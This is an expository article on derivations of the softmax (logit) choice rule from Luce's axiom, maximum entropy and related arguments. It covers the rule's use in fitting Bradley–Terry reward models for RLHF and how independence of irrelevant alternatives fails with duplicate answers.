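# Derivations of the Softmax Choice Rule from Maximum Entropy, Random Utility and Costly Information

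## The softmax rule and the background its derivations need

The softmax rule, which economists call the logit rule, is a formula for the probability that a person picks each option from a menu. It is a model of imperfect choice: the person leans toward better options but sometimes takes a worse one. Write u(a) for the utility of option a, meaning the payoff that the chooser acts on. The probability of choosing a is then

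P(a) = exp(βu(a)) / Σ exp(βu(b)),

where the sum runs over every option b on the menu, a included. The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly utility differences govern choice. At β = 0 the person picks uniformly at random, and as β goes to infinity the person always picks the best option.

Suppose a person chooses among three options, A, B and C, with utilities 2, 1 and 0, and β = 1. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. So the person picks A with probability 0.665, B with probability 0.245 and C with probability 0.090. With the same utilities and β = 3, the probability of picking A would be 0.950.

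With only two options, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(βu(a)) leaves

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(a) − u(b)))),

an S-shaped logistic curve in the utility difference. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model and use it to fit scores to pairwise comparisons. With β = 1, the person picks A over B with probability 0.731 and A over C with probability 0.881. Absolute levels drop out, so options worth 101 and 100 also give 0.731. The model is older than its name. Ernst Zermelo used it in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. The general rule has collected aliases too: *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives "multinomial logit" and "Gibbs measure", and AI researchers often speak of "Boltzmann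 rationality".

Reward learning, which tries to infer people's preferences from their choices, relies heavily on the softmax rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators compare two answers from a language model, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model that scores answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry objective as the most common way to fit this model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same likelihood to derive direct preference optimization, which tunes the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, also apply the softmax rule to demonstrations, physical corrections and a person's decision to switch a robot off.

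### Utility, reward and what choices reveal

Reward is the value that a learning system tries to recover from human choices. It may differ from the chooser's utility. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a labeler who favors a confident but wrong answer. For example, if the correct answer's reward is 1 higher, but the labeler's taste for confidence adds 0.8 to the utility of the wrong answer, the utility difference is only 0.2. At β = 1, the labeler then picks the correct answer 55% of the time instead of 73%. The softmax rule could describe this labeler perfectly and the learned reward would still be wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that developers train the reward model to approximate human preferences, and nobody observes the true reward. Effort can also make utility differ from reward, and Jeon and colleagues note that their framework could let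 people trade off reward against their own effort.

Log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities, are the natural way to infer utilities from choices. In the example, the ratio for A and B is 0.665/0.245, or about 2.718, so the log odds are 1. For A and C they are 2. Under the softmax rule, log odds equal β times the utility difference, so equal steps in utility multiply the odds by the same factor.

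Other curves lack that property. A link function is any curve that turns a utility difference into a choice probability, and the logistic is one of several. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, lists the normal curve, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone had used in the 1920s, an arctangent curve, and a straight line with its ends cut off. If the normal curve is stretched to agree with the logistic at a difference of 1, both give 0.731 there. At a difference of 2, the logistic gives 0.881 and the normal 0.891. Few data sets are enough to distinguish these values, and Hamilton and colleagues say the fitted models are usually very similar. At a difference of 4, the figures are 0.982 and 0.993, so a chooser who follows the logistic errs about two and a half times as often as one who follows the normal curve. A developer who takes 0.993 from an evaluator on the normal curve and converts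 it back with the logistic gets a utility difference of about 5 instead of the true 4.

Choices also don't determine the scale of utility. If we multiply all the utilities in the example by ten, to 20, 10 and 0, and cut β to 0.1, every probability stays the same, because β and utility enter the formula only as a product. Someone who picks A over B 73% of the time may therefore have a strong preference but choose inconsistently, or have a weak preference and choose more carefully. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that any claim about the right temperature is vacuous until the scale of reward is fixed.

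This ambiguity does little harm if β is the same everywhere, because the scale of the learned reward absorbs it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a constant β as the standard assumption and proposes letting β vary with the context of the comparison. If β does vary, the same 73% indicates a utility difference of 0.5 for an evaluator with β = 2 and a difference of 2 for one with β = 0.5. We cannot tell from the choices in that one comparison which evaluator made them.

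### When the rule can fail

A worse problem arises when the utilities are inferred from the choices themselves. Suppose an evaluator faces the same three answers many times and picks them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Let the "utilities" be the logarithms of those shares: −0.693, −1.204 and −1.609. With β = 1, the softmax formula returns exactly 50%, 30% and 20%, because exponentiating undoes the logarithm. The same construction works for any set of positive probabilities from a single menu, including those of someone who usually picks the worst answer on purpose. So choices from one menu, however many, cannot test the rule when the utilities are inferred from them.

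Breitmoser (2018), in *The Axiomatic Foundation of Logit*, distinguishes "unconditional" logit, where some set of numbers makes the softmax formula fit, from "conditional" logit, where the chooser's true utilities, scaled by β, do. Only the conditional version lets anyone infer what the chooser values. The two are easy to confuse. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, defines utility as a multiple of the logarithm of an option's choice weight, which makes the policy a softmax by construction, and acknowledges that the motive is practical.

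The rule becomes testable when something other than the choices determines the utilities. Suppose the three options pay $2, $1 and $0, and the chooser's utility equals the payment. The utilities are equally spaced, so under the rule the log odds between neighboring options should be equal. But shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give log odds of 0.511 for the top pair and 0.405 for the bottom pair. No value of β fits both, so the rule is false for this chooser.

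The rule also becomes testable when the same numbers must fit several menus. If the middle option is removed from the 50–30–20 menu, the fitted numbers imply that the person will choose the top option over the bottom one 71.4% of the time (50 out of 70). If the observed share is 60%, the rule has failed. This tests the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities does not depend on which other options are available.

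Pairwise comparisons, which reward models are usually trained on, work the same way. A single pair cannot be used to test the Bradley–Terry model, but ten answers form 45 pairs, and the model has only nine free numbers to fit them because one of the ten scores can be set to zero. Under the model, odds multiply along a chain. If an evaluator picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.731 each, the odds are 2.718 both times, so the odds for A over C must be 7.389, a probability of 0.881. Hamilton and colleagues trace this condition to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1955 as a starting point for rating chess players.

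### Three measures of information

Several derivations of the rule use measures from information theory. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It equals minus the sum of p log p over the options, where p is the probability of each option, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 have an entropy of 0.832 nats. The maximum for three options is 1.099 nats, when all three are equally likely, and the entropy is 0 when one option is certain.

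KL divergence measures how far a distribution p departs from a reference distribution q, as the sum of p log(p/q) over all outcomes. The example's probabilities depart from a uniform reference by 0.266 nats, which is the difference between the uniform distribution's entropy (1.099) and their own (0.832). Swapping the two distributions gives 0.309, so the order matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. RLHF also uses it as a penalty that keeps the tuned language model close to the model it started from.

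The mutual information between two variables is the expected reduction in entropy about one from observing the other. Suppose one of two answers is better and an onlooker thinks each is equally likely to be the better one, so the onlooker's entropy is 0.693 nats. An evaluator then picks the better answer with probability 73.1%, whichever it is. Seeing the pick reduces the onlooker's entropy to 0.582 nats, so the mutual information between the pick and the truth is 0.111 nats. If the evaluator were always right, it would be the full 0.693 nats. Jeon and colleagues propose using mutual information to decide what kind of feedback a robot should ask for next.

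### Five derivations and three aims

McFadden pointed out that the softmax rule can be used, and misused, without any theory of choice behind it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends the Bradley–Terry model for roughly this kind of use because it gives a simple loss function, and treats it as a local approximation to a messier feedback process. A derivation is meant to give a reason for choosing this curve over its rivals. Hamilton and colleagues collect more than twenty derivations of the Bradley–Terry model alone, including one that uses the "winner stays on" convention at pub pool tables. Five arguments bear most directly on human choice.

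- Luce's choice axiom: if the ratio of two options' probabilities ignores the rest of the menu and rises with the difference in their utilities alone, then on menus of three or more options it must be exponential in that difference.
- Maximum entropy: of all the distributions over a menu that yield a given expected utility, a softmax distribution has the highest entropy.
- Random utility: a person who adds independent noise from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that arises as a limit of maxima of many random draws) to each utility, and then takes the highest total, chooses with softmax probabilities.
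- Costs of precision: an agent that pays for departing from a default way of choosing, in proportion to the KL divergence, does best with softmax probabilities weighted by that default.
- Rational inattention: a person who buys information about the options at a fixed price per nat of mutual information ends up with softmax probabilities, tilted toward options that looked good beforehand.

These arguments do not all have the same conclusion. A derivation could establish how people do choose, how an agent with limited time or attention ought to choose, or what an observer with little information should believe about someone's choice.

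Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another, even when the mathematics is identical. Luce wanted to model human choice, while Pitis uses a version of Luce's condition to prescribe what an artificial agent should do. An experiment in which most people violated the condition would count against Luce's use of it but not Pitis's. Conversely, a model can predict people's choices exactly without giving any reason to choose that way. Suppose a light flashes red 70% of the time and green otherwise, at random, and people guess red on 70% of trials, which psychologists call probability matching. They are right 58% of the time, but would be right 70% of the time if they always guessed red.

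The observer's case is the easiest to confuse with the others, because the observer's probabilities are about somebody else's behavior. Someone who knows only that a colleague commutes by bus or by train might reasonably give each a probability of one half, even though the colleague may take the train every day. These probabilities reflect the observer's ignorance and don't imply that the colleague chooses at random.

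Even when the softmax rule fits choice frequencies well, the fit doesn't show whether the rule describes each individual or only the population. McFadden observed that one person whose utilities fluctuate from trial to trial is formally equivalent to a population of people with different but fixed utilities, each of whom chooses once. If 665 people in a thousand take A, 245 take B and 90 take C, the proportions match the running example to three decimal places, yet each person may have picked their own favorite without any noise.

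## Luce's choice axiom and the exponential form

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a condition on choice probabilities and proved that, under it, every option carries a fixed weight. Imagine someone who narrows a menu to a shortlist and then chooses from the shortlist. Write p(a, M) for the probability of choosing option a from menu M, and p(S, M) for the probability that the choice from M falls somewhere in the shortlist S. Luce's choice axiom is that

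p(a, M) = p(a, S) × p(S, M)

for every shortlist S that contains a. In other words, going through a shortlist makes no difference to the final probabilities. Luce also assumed that each option in a pair has some chance of being the choice, a condition that Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, call positivity.

The proof is short. Let M be the largest menu and let w(a) = p(a, M). Dividing both sides of the axiom by p(S, M), which is the sum of w(b) over the shortlist, gives

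p(a, S) = w(a) / Σ w(b).

So the same weights work for every smaller menu, and they are unique up to a common multiple. The ratio of the probabilities of options a and b is w(a)/w(b) whatever else is available, which is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Conversely, if all the ratios stay the same when the menu shrinks, the remaining probabilities must all scale up by the same factor, which is the choice axiom.

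Positivity excludes a perfect maximizer, who never picks the worse option. It is also awkward for real data sets, which almost always include options that nobody chose. Horan notes this problem in *Extended Luce Rules* and extends Luce's approach to cover such options. Luce himself limited the axiom to simple decisions. As Hamilton and colleagues recount, he thought that people make many choices in stages, and that the result of a complex choice probably depends on how they group the options along the way.

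### From weights to utilities

Luce's theorem does not explain where the weights come from. If v(a) is the logarithm of w(a), the formula looks like softmax, but only in Breitmoser's unconditional sense, because v merely summarizes the choices. A person who picks options with probability proportional to their utilities will pick an option worth 2 over one worth 1 two-thirds of the time, but an option worth 101 over one worth 100 only 50.2% of the time. These probabilities satisfy Luce's axiom, but no softmax rule in those utilities can produce both, because softmax depends only on the utility difference, which is 1 in each pair.

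The number v may also include things other than utility. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues study a version in which v(a) is a utility term plus a bias toward a that comes from memory or prior information. A difference in v between two answers could come from either term. The utility term grows as the person gets more time to deliberate, while the bias stays the same, so an analyst who sees choices under several deadlines can separate them.

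To get exp(βu), we need a further premise: the odds of a over b depend only on the difference in their utilities. Write ψ(d) for the odds at a difference of d. Now take a menu of three options, where a is better than b by x, and b is better than c by y. The probability of b cancels in

p(a)/p(c) = p(a)/p(b) × p(b)/p(c),

so the premise gives

ψ(x + y) = ψ(x)ψ(y).

This is Cauchy's multiplicative equation. If ψ(1) is about 2.718, then ψ(2) must be its square, 7.389, and ψ(½) must be its square root, 1.649. In the same way, ψ(1) determines ψ at every fraction. Irrational differences require one more assumption, that the odds rise with the utility difference. Then ψ(√2), for example, lies between the values of ψ at fractions just below and just above √2, and those values converge to a single number as the fractions approach √2. The result is ψ(d) = exp(βd), where β is the logarithm of ψ(1).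 Without the assumption that the odds rise, the equation has other solutions, but they are too erratic to be plausible models of choice. According to Pitis, Luce used this argument and credited the technical proof to Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick, who gave it in 1957.

The premise that choice probabilities depend only on utility differences is strong. If utility equals money, it implies that a person picks $2 over $1 exactly as reliably as $1,002 over $1,001, which is hard to believe. A defender can reply that utility is the logarithm of money. Then exp(βu) is the dollar amount raised to the power β, and the choice between $1,002 and $1,001 is nearly a coin flip. But the premise, like the softmax rule, has content only if something other than the choice frequencies fixes the utility scale. Pitis takes the scale from preferences over gambles, which determine utility differences up to a common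 multiple.

### What pairs leave open

The derivation needs a menu of at least three options so that a third can link the odds. With only two, IIA is empty because removing one leaves no choice, so any increasing link function satisfies it, including the normal cumulative distribution function. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because IIA compares menus that share two options, and two different pairs share at most one. IIA therefore places no constraint on a data set that consists only of pairwise comparisons, which is what most reward models learn from. Pitis accepts that softmax is natural in this setting but that IIA does not imply it.

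The normal curve can't serve as ψ on a menu of three. If it matches the logistic at a difference of 1, it gives odds of about 8.2 at a difference of 2. But when three options are spaced 1 apart, the odds between the outer two must equal the product of the odds between adjacent options, which is e² ≈ 7.389. Someone with normally distributed noise can still choose among three options, but the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two of them then depends on the third.

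Good's condition that odds multiply along a chain, the product rule, does constrain pairs:

odds(i over j) × odds(j over k) = odds(i over k).

This forces the Bradley–Terry form. Let s(i) be the log odds of answer i over a fixed reference answer r, which can be any answer. The odds of i over j are the odds of i over r times the odds of r over j, so the log odds of i over j are s(i) − s(j), which is the Bradley–Terry model with scores s. The scores need not be proportional to utilities. If the odds also depend only on utility differences, Cauchy's equation applies again and s(i) equals βu(i) plus a constant.

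Hamilton and colleagues also give an equivalent form of the rule, which requires the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A to be exactly as likely as the reverse cycle. With probabilities of 0.731 for A over B, 0.731 for B over C and 0.881 for A over C, each cycle has a probability of 0.064. If the probability of A over C is instead 0.891, as the normal curve gives, the first cycle has a probability of 0.058, while the second stays at 0.064.

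Good's rule is weaker than the product rule for odds. It requires only that if j beats k more often than j beats l, then i also beats k more often than i beats l. Every strictly increasing link function satisfies this, so it gives no reason to prefer the logistic. Thomas Jech offered an argument for the product rule in 1983. Suppose we can compare i and k only through j. We count a win for i if i beats j and j beats k, count a win for k if both results are reversed, and reserve judgment otherwise. The odds of i over k then follow the product rule. Jech concluded that this was the only correct way to compare teams' records in an incomplete tournament, a conclusion that Hamilton and colleagues find a little bold. The argument gives a sensible estimate for a missing comparison, but the result might be different if i and k actually met.

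In *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm characterize Luce's rule for any collection of menus, including collections that contain only pairs.

### Pitis on chance and choice

Pitis adds to Luce's argument a theory of what a menu is worth to an artificial agent. The theory starts from a conflict with expected utility theory, whose independence axiom makes a gamble worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. By that measure, a menu of options worth 2 and 1 is worth 1.731 to a softmax chooser with β = 1. Adding an option worth 0 makes the chooser worse off, lowering the menu's value to 1.575, because the chooser sometimes takes that option.

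Pitis responds by separating chance from choice. Chance is randomness that the environment imposes, and there the independence axiom holds. At a point of choice the agent can still adapt, so the menu may be worth more than a lottery with the same probabilities. Two conditions then govern choice:

- Policy IIA: the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on their utility difference.
- Value IIA: an option's probability depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.

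Pitis adds two monotonicity conditions: better options get higher probabilities, and improving an option never lowers the value of the menu. Together with expected utility over chance outcomes, these imply the softmax rule and give every menu the value (1/β) log Σ exp(βu(b)), which equals expected utility plus 1/β times the entropy of the choice. With β = 1 and options worth 2, 1 and 0, the value is about 2.41, of which 1.575 is expected utility and 0.832 is entropy. Removing the worst option lowers the value by 0.094, and removing the best lowers it by 1.094. An option's choice probability equals 1 − exp(−β × loss), where the loss is the drop in value from removing that option. This gives 0.090 for the worst option and 0.665 for the best.

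The softmax part of the proof uses the functional equation above. For the value part, Pitis builds a menu one option at a time. Adding B and then C must give the same total as adding C and then B, and only a logarithmic formula achieves this for all probabilities. Applying the formula at every step of a longer task gives the soft Bellman equation, which is standard in reinforcement learning for agents whose objective includes an entropy bonus.

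Pitis acknowledges the theorem's limits. Value IIA is a strong assumption on which much of the result depends, and the theorem also assumes that being able to choose is valuable. The axioms don't determine β, and with two options they imply neither the softmax rule nor the value formula. The theorem adds little to Luce on why people would choose by softmax, because its new part concerns the value of menus, which choice frequencies alone don't reveal.

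### Independence across unrelated decisions

Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2023), in *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit*, derive the exponential form without assuming IIA. They consider decisions whose payoffs add up, such as two test questions that each pay $1 for a correct answer. They assume decomposability, meaning that the probability of any combination of answers is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. Someone who gets each question right two-thirds of the time gets both right four-ninths of the time. They also assume continuity, so that small changes in payoffs cause small changes in probabilities, and monotonicity, so that a higher payoff never gets a lower probability. Options with equal payoffs therefore get equal probabilities. The only rules that satisfy all three conditions are softmax rules in the payoffs.

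Suppose the same person also chooses between $2 and $0. Taking the $2 and getting both questions wrong pays $2 in total, and so does taking the $0 and getting both right. The two combinations must be equally likely:

P($2) × ⅓ × ⅓ = P($0) × ⅔ × ⅔.

So the odds of $2 over $0 are 4, the square of the odds on a single question, as Cauchy's equation requires. A single choice probability can determine all the others. If someone picks the worst option 5% of the time from a menu of $0, $2 and $7, they must pick the $7 option 83.8% of the time. The argument works even when each decision has only two options, where IIA imposes no constraint, because two pairs combine into a menu of four.

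Normal noise fails this test. Suppose three decisions have 9, 6 and 6 at stake, and each option has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Getting only the first decision wrong leaves a total of 12, and getting only the other two wrong leaves 9. Yet the better combination is slightly less likely, because the normal curve's thin tails make one large mistake rarer than two medium ones. Both have probabilities of around one in ten billion, so the failure has little practical importance. The proof requires combinations of choices with higher total payoffs to be more likely, but it is not obvious why this should hold for a person's mistakes on unrelated questions.

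Independence is also doubtful for a group of people, because those who get the first question right are more likely to get the second right too. Sandomirskiy and colleagues therefore assume only that the probabilities for one decision stay the same whether or not an unrelated decision accompanies it, and they allow the answers to be correlated. This leaves mixtures of softmax rules with different values of β or, where outcomes have several dimensions such as money and time, different tastes.

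Such a mixture is generally not a softmax rule. Suppose half of the evaluators in a pool have β = 2 and the other half have β = 0.5. The pool picks the better answer 75.2% of the time when the utility difference is 1 and 85.7% of the time when it is 2. The corresponding odds are 3.03 and 5.97, but the second would be 9.16 if the pool followed the product rule, as each evaluator does.

### Debreu's objection

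The economist Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection to IIA in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and it became famous as a story about buses. A commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in color, which the commuter doesn't care about. We would expect the car to keep its 50% and the buses to get 25% each. Under IIA, however, the car and the red bus must stay equally likely, and since the two buses are also equally likely, the car's share falls from 50% to a third.

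Decomposability offers no escape. If the three options have equal payoffs, monotonicity already gives each of them a third.

One possible defense is to apply IIA only to distinct options and count the two buses as one. This fits Luce's restriction to simple decisions, since the commuter plausibly decides between car and bus first and then takes whichever bus comes. But similarity comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how similar two options must be to count as one. This problem comes up constantly with text. Pitis imagines a language model that chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. Softmax gives each response a probability of one-eleventh, so the paraphrases together get about 91% and the distinct response about 9%. This reduces variety, though not reward, and the effect grows with the number of ways to say the same thing.

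IIA can also fail for reasons other than similarity. Pitis gives the example of Thompson sampling, in which an agent unsure of its options' values draws one guess for each and picks the option with the highest. Suppose the agent thinks a is worth 2 or 5 and b is worth 0 or 4, all with even chances, and is certain that c is worth 3. Choosing between a and b, it picks a in three of the four equally likely cases. When c is added, it picks a in two cases and b in one, so the ratio of a to b falls from 3 to 2, even though c does not resemble a and the agent is behaving sensibly.

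### Duplicates in reward learning

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) showed that duplicates can cause a softmax model fitted to human choices to assign a higher reward to the less popular kind of answer. Suppose 60% of people like one kind of answer and 40% like another, and each person is indifferent among answers of the kind they like. If evaluators choose among two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, the two popular answers split their supporters and get 30% each, while the third gets 40%. The fitted reward is then higher for the less popular kind by log(4/3), or 0.288. If evaluators had compared one answer of each kind, the reward would have been higher for the popular kind by 0.405.

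They then tested this by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 usually gave shorter answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the evaluators, who chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of answers picked the preferred one in around 70% of test cases. When each training menu had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing. The experiment used one main prompt and simulated evaluators, but the same arithmetic applies whenever near-duplicates split a vote.

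Ordinary reward learning and direct preference optimization avoid this failure when each comparison has two answers, but some other methods do not. Xu and colleagues describe one such method, inclusive learning, which trains a language model so that the ratio of its probabilities for two answers matches the ratio at which people choose them. Suppose there are ten short answers and a hundred long ones, and 60% of people prefer the short ones while 40% prefer the long ones. Each short answer gets 1.5 times the probability of each long one, but because there are fewer short answers, together they get only 15/115, or 13%, of the total probability, even though most people prefer them.

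Later work suggests that relying on pairwise comparisons hides the problem more than it solves it. In the bus example, a commuter who follows IIA and one who treats the buses as a single option both choose 50–50 in every pair, so only a menu of three can distinguish them. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that when utilities have correlated normal noise, no amount of pairwise data identifies the correlations, but choices of the best of three do. It also reports that modeling the correlations improved personalization on several real data sets. So a developer who wants to learn which answers people treat as alike needs menus of three, but fitting a softmax model to that data is harmful.

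Adding a third option can reverse the preference RLHF learns between two others, even when evaluators compare only two at a time. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), standard RLHF almost always chose option B over option R, in line with the majority. After a third option, G, was added to the data, RLHF put nearly all the probability on R. A softmax rule with fixed scores can't reverse a preference in this way, but here the extra comparisons changed the scores. Maximal lotteries, a voting method that the paper proposes as an alternative, still chose B.

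### Nested logit

The standard repair is nested logit, which Daniel McFadden published in 1978. The modeler sorts similar options into groups called nests. Within nest k, the person follows a softmax rule with its own inverse temperature β_k. The nest as a whole has the value

V_k = (1/β_k) log Σ exp(β_k u(b)),

where the sum runs over the options in the nest, and the person picks a nest with probability proportional to exp(μV_k). If μ equals every β_k, this reduces to the ordinary softmax rule. If μ is smaller than β_k, a new option takes its share mostly from others in its own nest.

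If the two buses are in one nest, the car is in another, and all utilities are 0, the bus nest has a weight of 2 raised to the power μ/β_k and the car has a weight of 1. The car gets 33% when μ/β_k is 1, as under IIA, and 41% when it is 0.5. As the ratio approaches 0, the car's share approaches the 50% we expected. Similarly, if ten paraphrases are in one nest and a distinct response is in another, the paraphrases get 76% in total at a ratio of 0.5 and 56% at 0.1.

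Nested models have worked well where it is easy to see which options are similar. Routes through a road network often share roads, and *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) reports that a nested model of route choice often fits better than one that assumes IIA. According to *Random Utility with Aggregation* (2025), nesting works best when the grouped options share highly correlated shocks to their utility, as the two buses do. But IIA still holds inside each nest, so the problem remains if the nests are badly drawn. Answers from a language model are harder to group than routes, whose overlaps appear on a map, because two answers may be alike in content but differ in tone. Pitis knew of no RLHF system built on nested logit as of July 2026.

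## Maximum entropy with expected utility held fixed

In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that someone with partial information should assign probabilities using the highest-entropy distribution that agrees with that information. This extends the older principle of insufficient reason, under which someone who knows nothing about three options gives each a probability of one third. If an observer knows only the utility of every option on a menu and the average utility a person gets from choosing, Jaynes's rule gives softmax probabilities for the person's choices.

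In the running example, A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose expected utility is fixed at about 1.575. If A has probability x, then B must have probability 1.575 − 2x and C must have probability x − 0.575, so x can be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.7875. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.375 and 0.025 have an entropy of 0.767 nats, and probabilities of 0.7, 0.175 and 0.125 have an entropy of 0.815 nats. Entropy is highest, at 0.832 nats, when the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which are the softmax probabilities for β = 1.

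To see why, write U for the known average. The observer maximizes −Σ p(a) log p(a) subject to Σ p(a)u(a) = U and Σ p(a) = 1. Lagrange's method gives each constraint a multiplier, here β and μ, and looks for the point where

−Σ p(a) log p(a) + β(Σ p(a)u(a) − U) − μ(Σ p(a) − 1)

is flat in every p(a). Setting the derivative to zero gives

−log p(a) − 1 + βu(a) − μ = 0,

so p(a) is exp(βu(a)) times a factor that is the same for every option. Because the probabilities sum to 1, that factor must be 1/Σ exp(βu(b)), and the result is the softmax rule. Entropy is strictly concave, so there is no other maximum.

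The inverse temperature β is therefore the number that makes the average utility equal U. Raising β always raises the average unless all the options have equal utility, so each average between the worst and the best utility has exactly one β. An average of 1.575 gives β = 1. An average of 1 gives β = 0, because choosing uniformly already produces that average and the constraint doesn't change what the observer would have believed without it. An average of 0.425 gives β = −1, which swaps the probabilities that A and C have at β = 1. The multiplier β is also the rate at which the highest attainable entropy falls as the required average rises. A chooser for whom precision uses up resources makes this trade between entropy and average utility deliberately, but Jaynes's observer doesn't assume that precision uses up any of the person's resources.

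### Pairs and shared constraints

When there are only two options and their utilities differ, fixing the expected utility determines the choice probabilities without any need to maximize entropy. If the utilities are 1 and 0, the expected utility equals the probability of choosing the better option, so an expected utility of 0.731 means that option is chosen with probability 0.731.

The principle also doesn't favor the logistic curve if the observer knows a separate average utility for each pair. Someone whose choices follow the normal curve might pick the better option 73.1% of the time when the utilities differ by 1 and 89.1% of the time when they differ by 2. The observer would match both figures exactly by using β = 1 for the first pair and β = 1.05 for the second.

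Entropy starts to matter when one constraint covers several pairs. Suppose the person faces these two pairs equally often, and the observer knows only that the choices earn 1.246 more, on average, than always taking the worse option. Total entropy is highest when both pairs share the same β, here 1, which gives probabilities of 0.731 and 0.881 for the better options. A normal curve with the same average gain gives 0.725 and 0.884, and its total entropy is lower by about 0.0001 nats out of 0.948. Maximizing entropy selects the logistic however small the difference is, but a difference this small gives an observer little reason to prefer the logistic unless they apply the principle very literally.

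### Bradley–Terry from win counts

A related derivation needs no utilities at all. Hamilton and colleagues credit it to Henery, who published it in 1986, and to Joe, who gave a fuller version in 1988, apparently without knowing of Henery's. Suppose evaluators compare answers i and j a total of m(i, j) times, and the observer knows only how many comparisons each answer won. The observer requires each answer's expected wins to equal its actual wins:

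w(i) = Σ m(i, j) p(i over j),

where the sum runs over the other answers j. Each win total gets its own multiplier. Maximizing the total entropy of all the comparisons then gives

log odds(i over j) = s(i) − s(j),

where s(i) is minus the multiplier for answer i. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and the scores are the multipliers with their signs reversed.

For example, suppose evaluators compare each pair of three answers 100 times. A wins 161 comparisons, B wins 100 and C wins 39. These totals don't determine the results within each pair. A could have beaten B 80 times, B could have beaten C 80 times, and A could have beaten C 81 times, but 73, 73 and 88 give the same totals. In general, the totals stay the same if we change A's wins over B, B's wins over C and C's wins over A by the same number. Entropy is highest where a small change of this kind no longer affects it. That happens when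 the log odds of A over B and of B over C add up to the log odds of A over C, which is Good's product rule. Maximum entropy therefore implies the rule that the axiomatic argument had to assume. In this example, the expected wins under the Bradley–Terry model are about 73, 73 and 88.

Hamilton and colleagues report Jech's argument for requiring expected wins to equal actual wins, which was that it makes no sense to claim, from the results alone, that a team should have won more games than it did. They object that this ignores luck in a finite number of games. For instance, an answer that has won all three of its comparisons gets a probability of 1 in each and an infinite score. They also describe an argument by David Firth that uses two ratings of a team. The first is its average chance of beating each of the others, and the second is its wins per match, with an easy match counting as more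 than one match and a hard one as less. The two ratings agree for every team if expected wins equal actual wins.

A more serious difficulty is that developers usually know the result of every comparison, not just the totals. If A beat B 80 times, the natural constraint sets the probability for that pair to 0.8, and maximizing entropy again adds nothing. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, counts as far from its predictions as 80, 80 and 81 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so keeping only the totals discards good evidence against the model. Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber showed in 1963 that if the win totals contain all the information in the data about the answers' strengths, the comparisons must follow the Bradley–Terry model. Deciding that only the totals matter therefore comes close to assuming that model.

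### Why mean utility?

The derivation from utilities has a similar weakness. Maximizing entropy with the average of any quantity f held fixed gives probabilities proportional to exp(λf), where λ is the multiplier. So the rule is exponential in utility because the observer knew the average utility. If the observer had known only that the person picks the best option 66.5% of the time, the other two options would each have had a probability of 16.75%, as if the person sometimes stopped paying attention and picked one of them at random. If the observer had known the average logarithm of utility instead, the probabilities would have been proportional to a power of utility. When that power is 1, the person picks options in proportion to their utilities.

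If f can be chosen freely, the method can produce any set of positive probabilities. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024), which seeks better models of the people robots work with, likewise notes that any distribution over paths is a softmax for some cost function.

The best argument for using mean utility is that, in expected utility theory, it measures how well someone chooses, so it is a natural one-number summary of competence. But using it requires knowing its value. In reward learning, the developer can't calculate the mean because the utilities are what they are trying to find out.

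Even in an experiment with known payoffs, the observer has only the average utility of past choices and must decide what it implies about the next one. Suppose a person picks A three times in a row, for an average of 2. If the observer sets the expected utility to 2, β becomes infinite and the observer is certain that the person will pick A forever. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary choice of each option to the record, the probability of A would be only two-thirds. A commenter on *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates*, a LessWrong post, raises the same worry and uses Laplace's rule to show that the past average and the expected utility of the next choice need not be equal.

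The constraint rule is the step from an observed average to an expected value. The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink argues in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* (1996) that Jaynes's justification for the usual version is unsatisfactory. Uffink also finds that whether maximum entropy conflicts with Bayesian updating depends crucially on which version of the rule is used.

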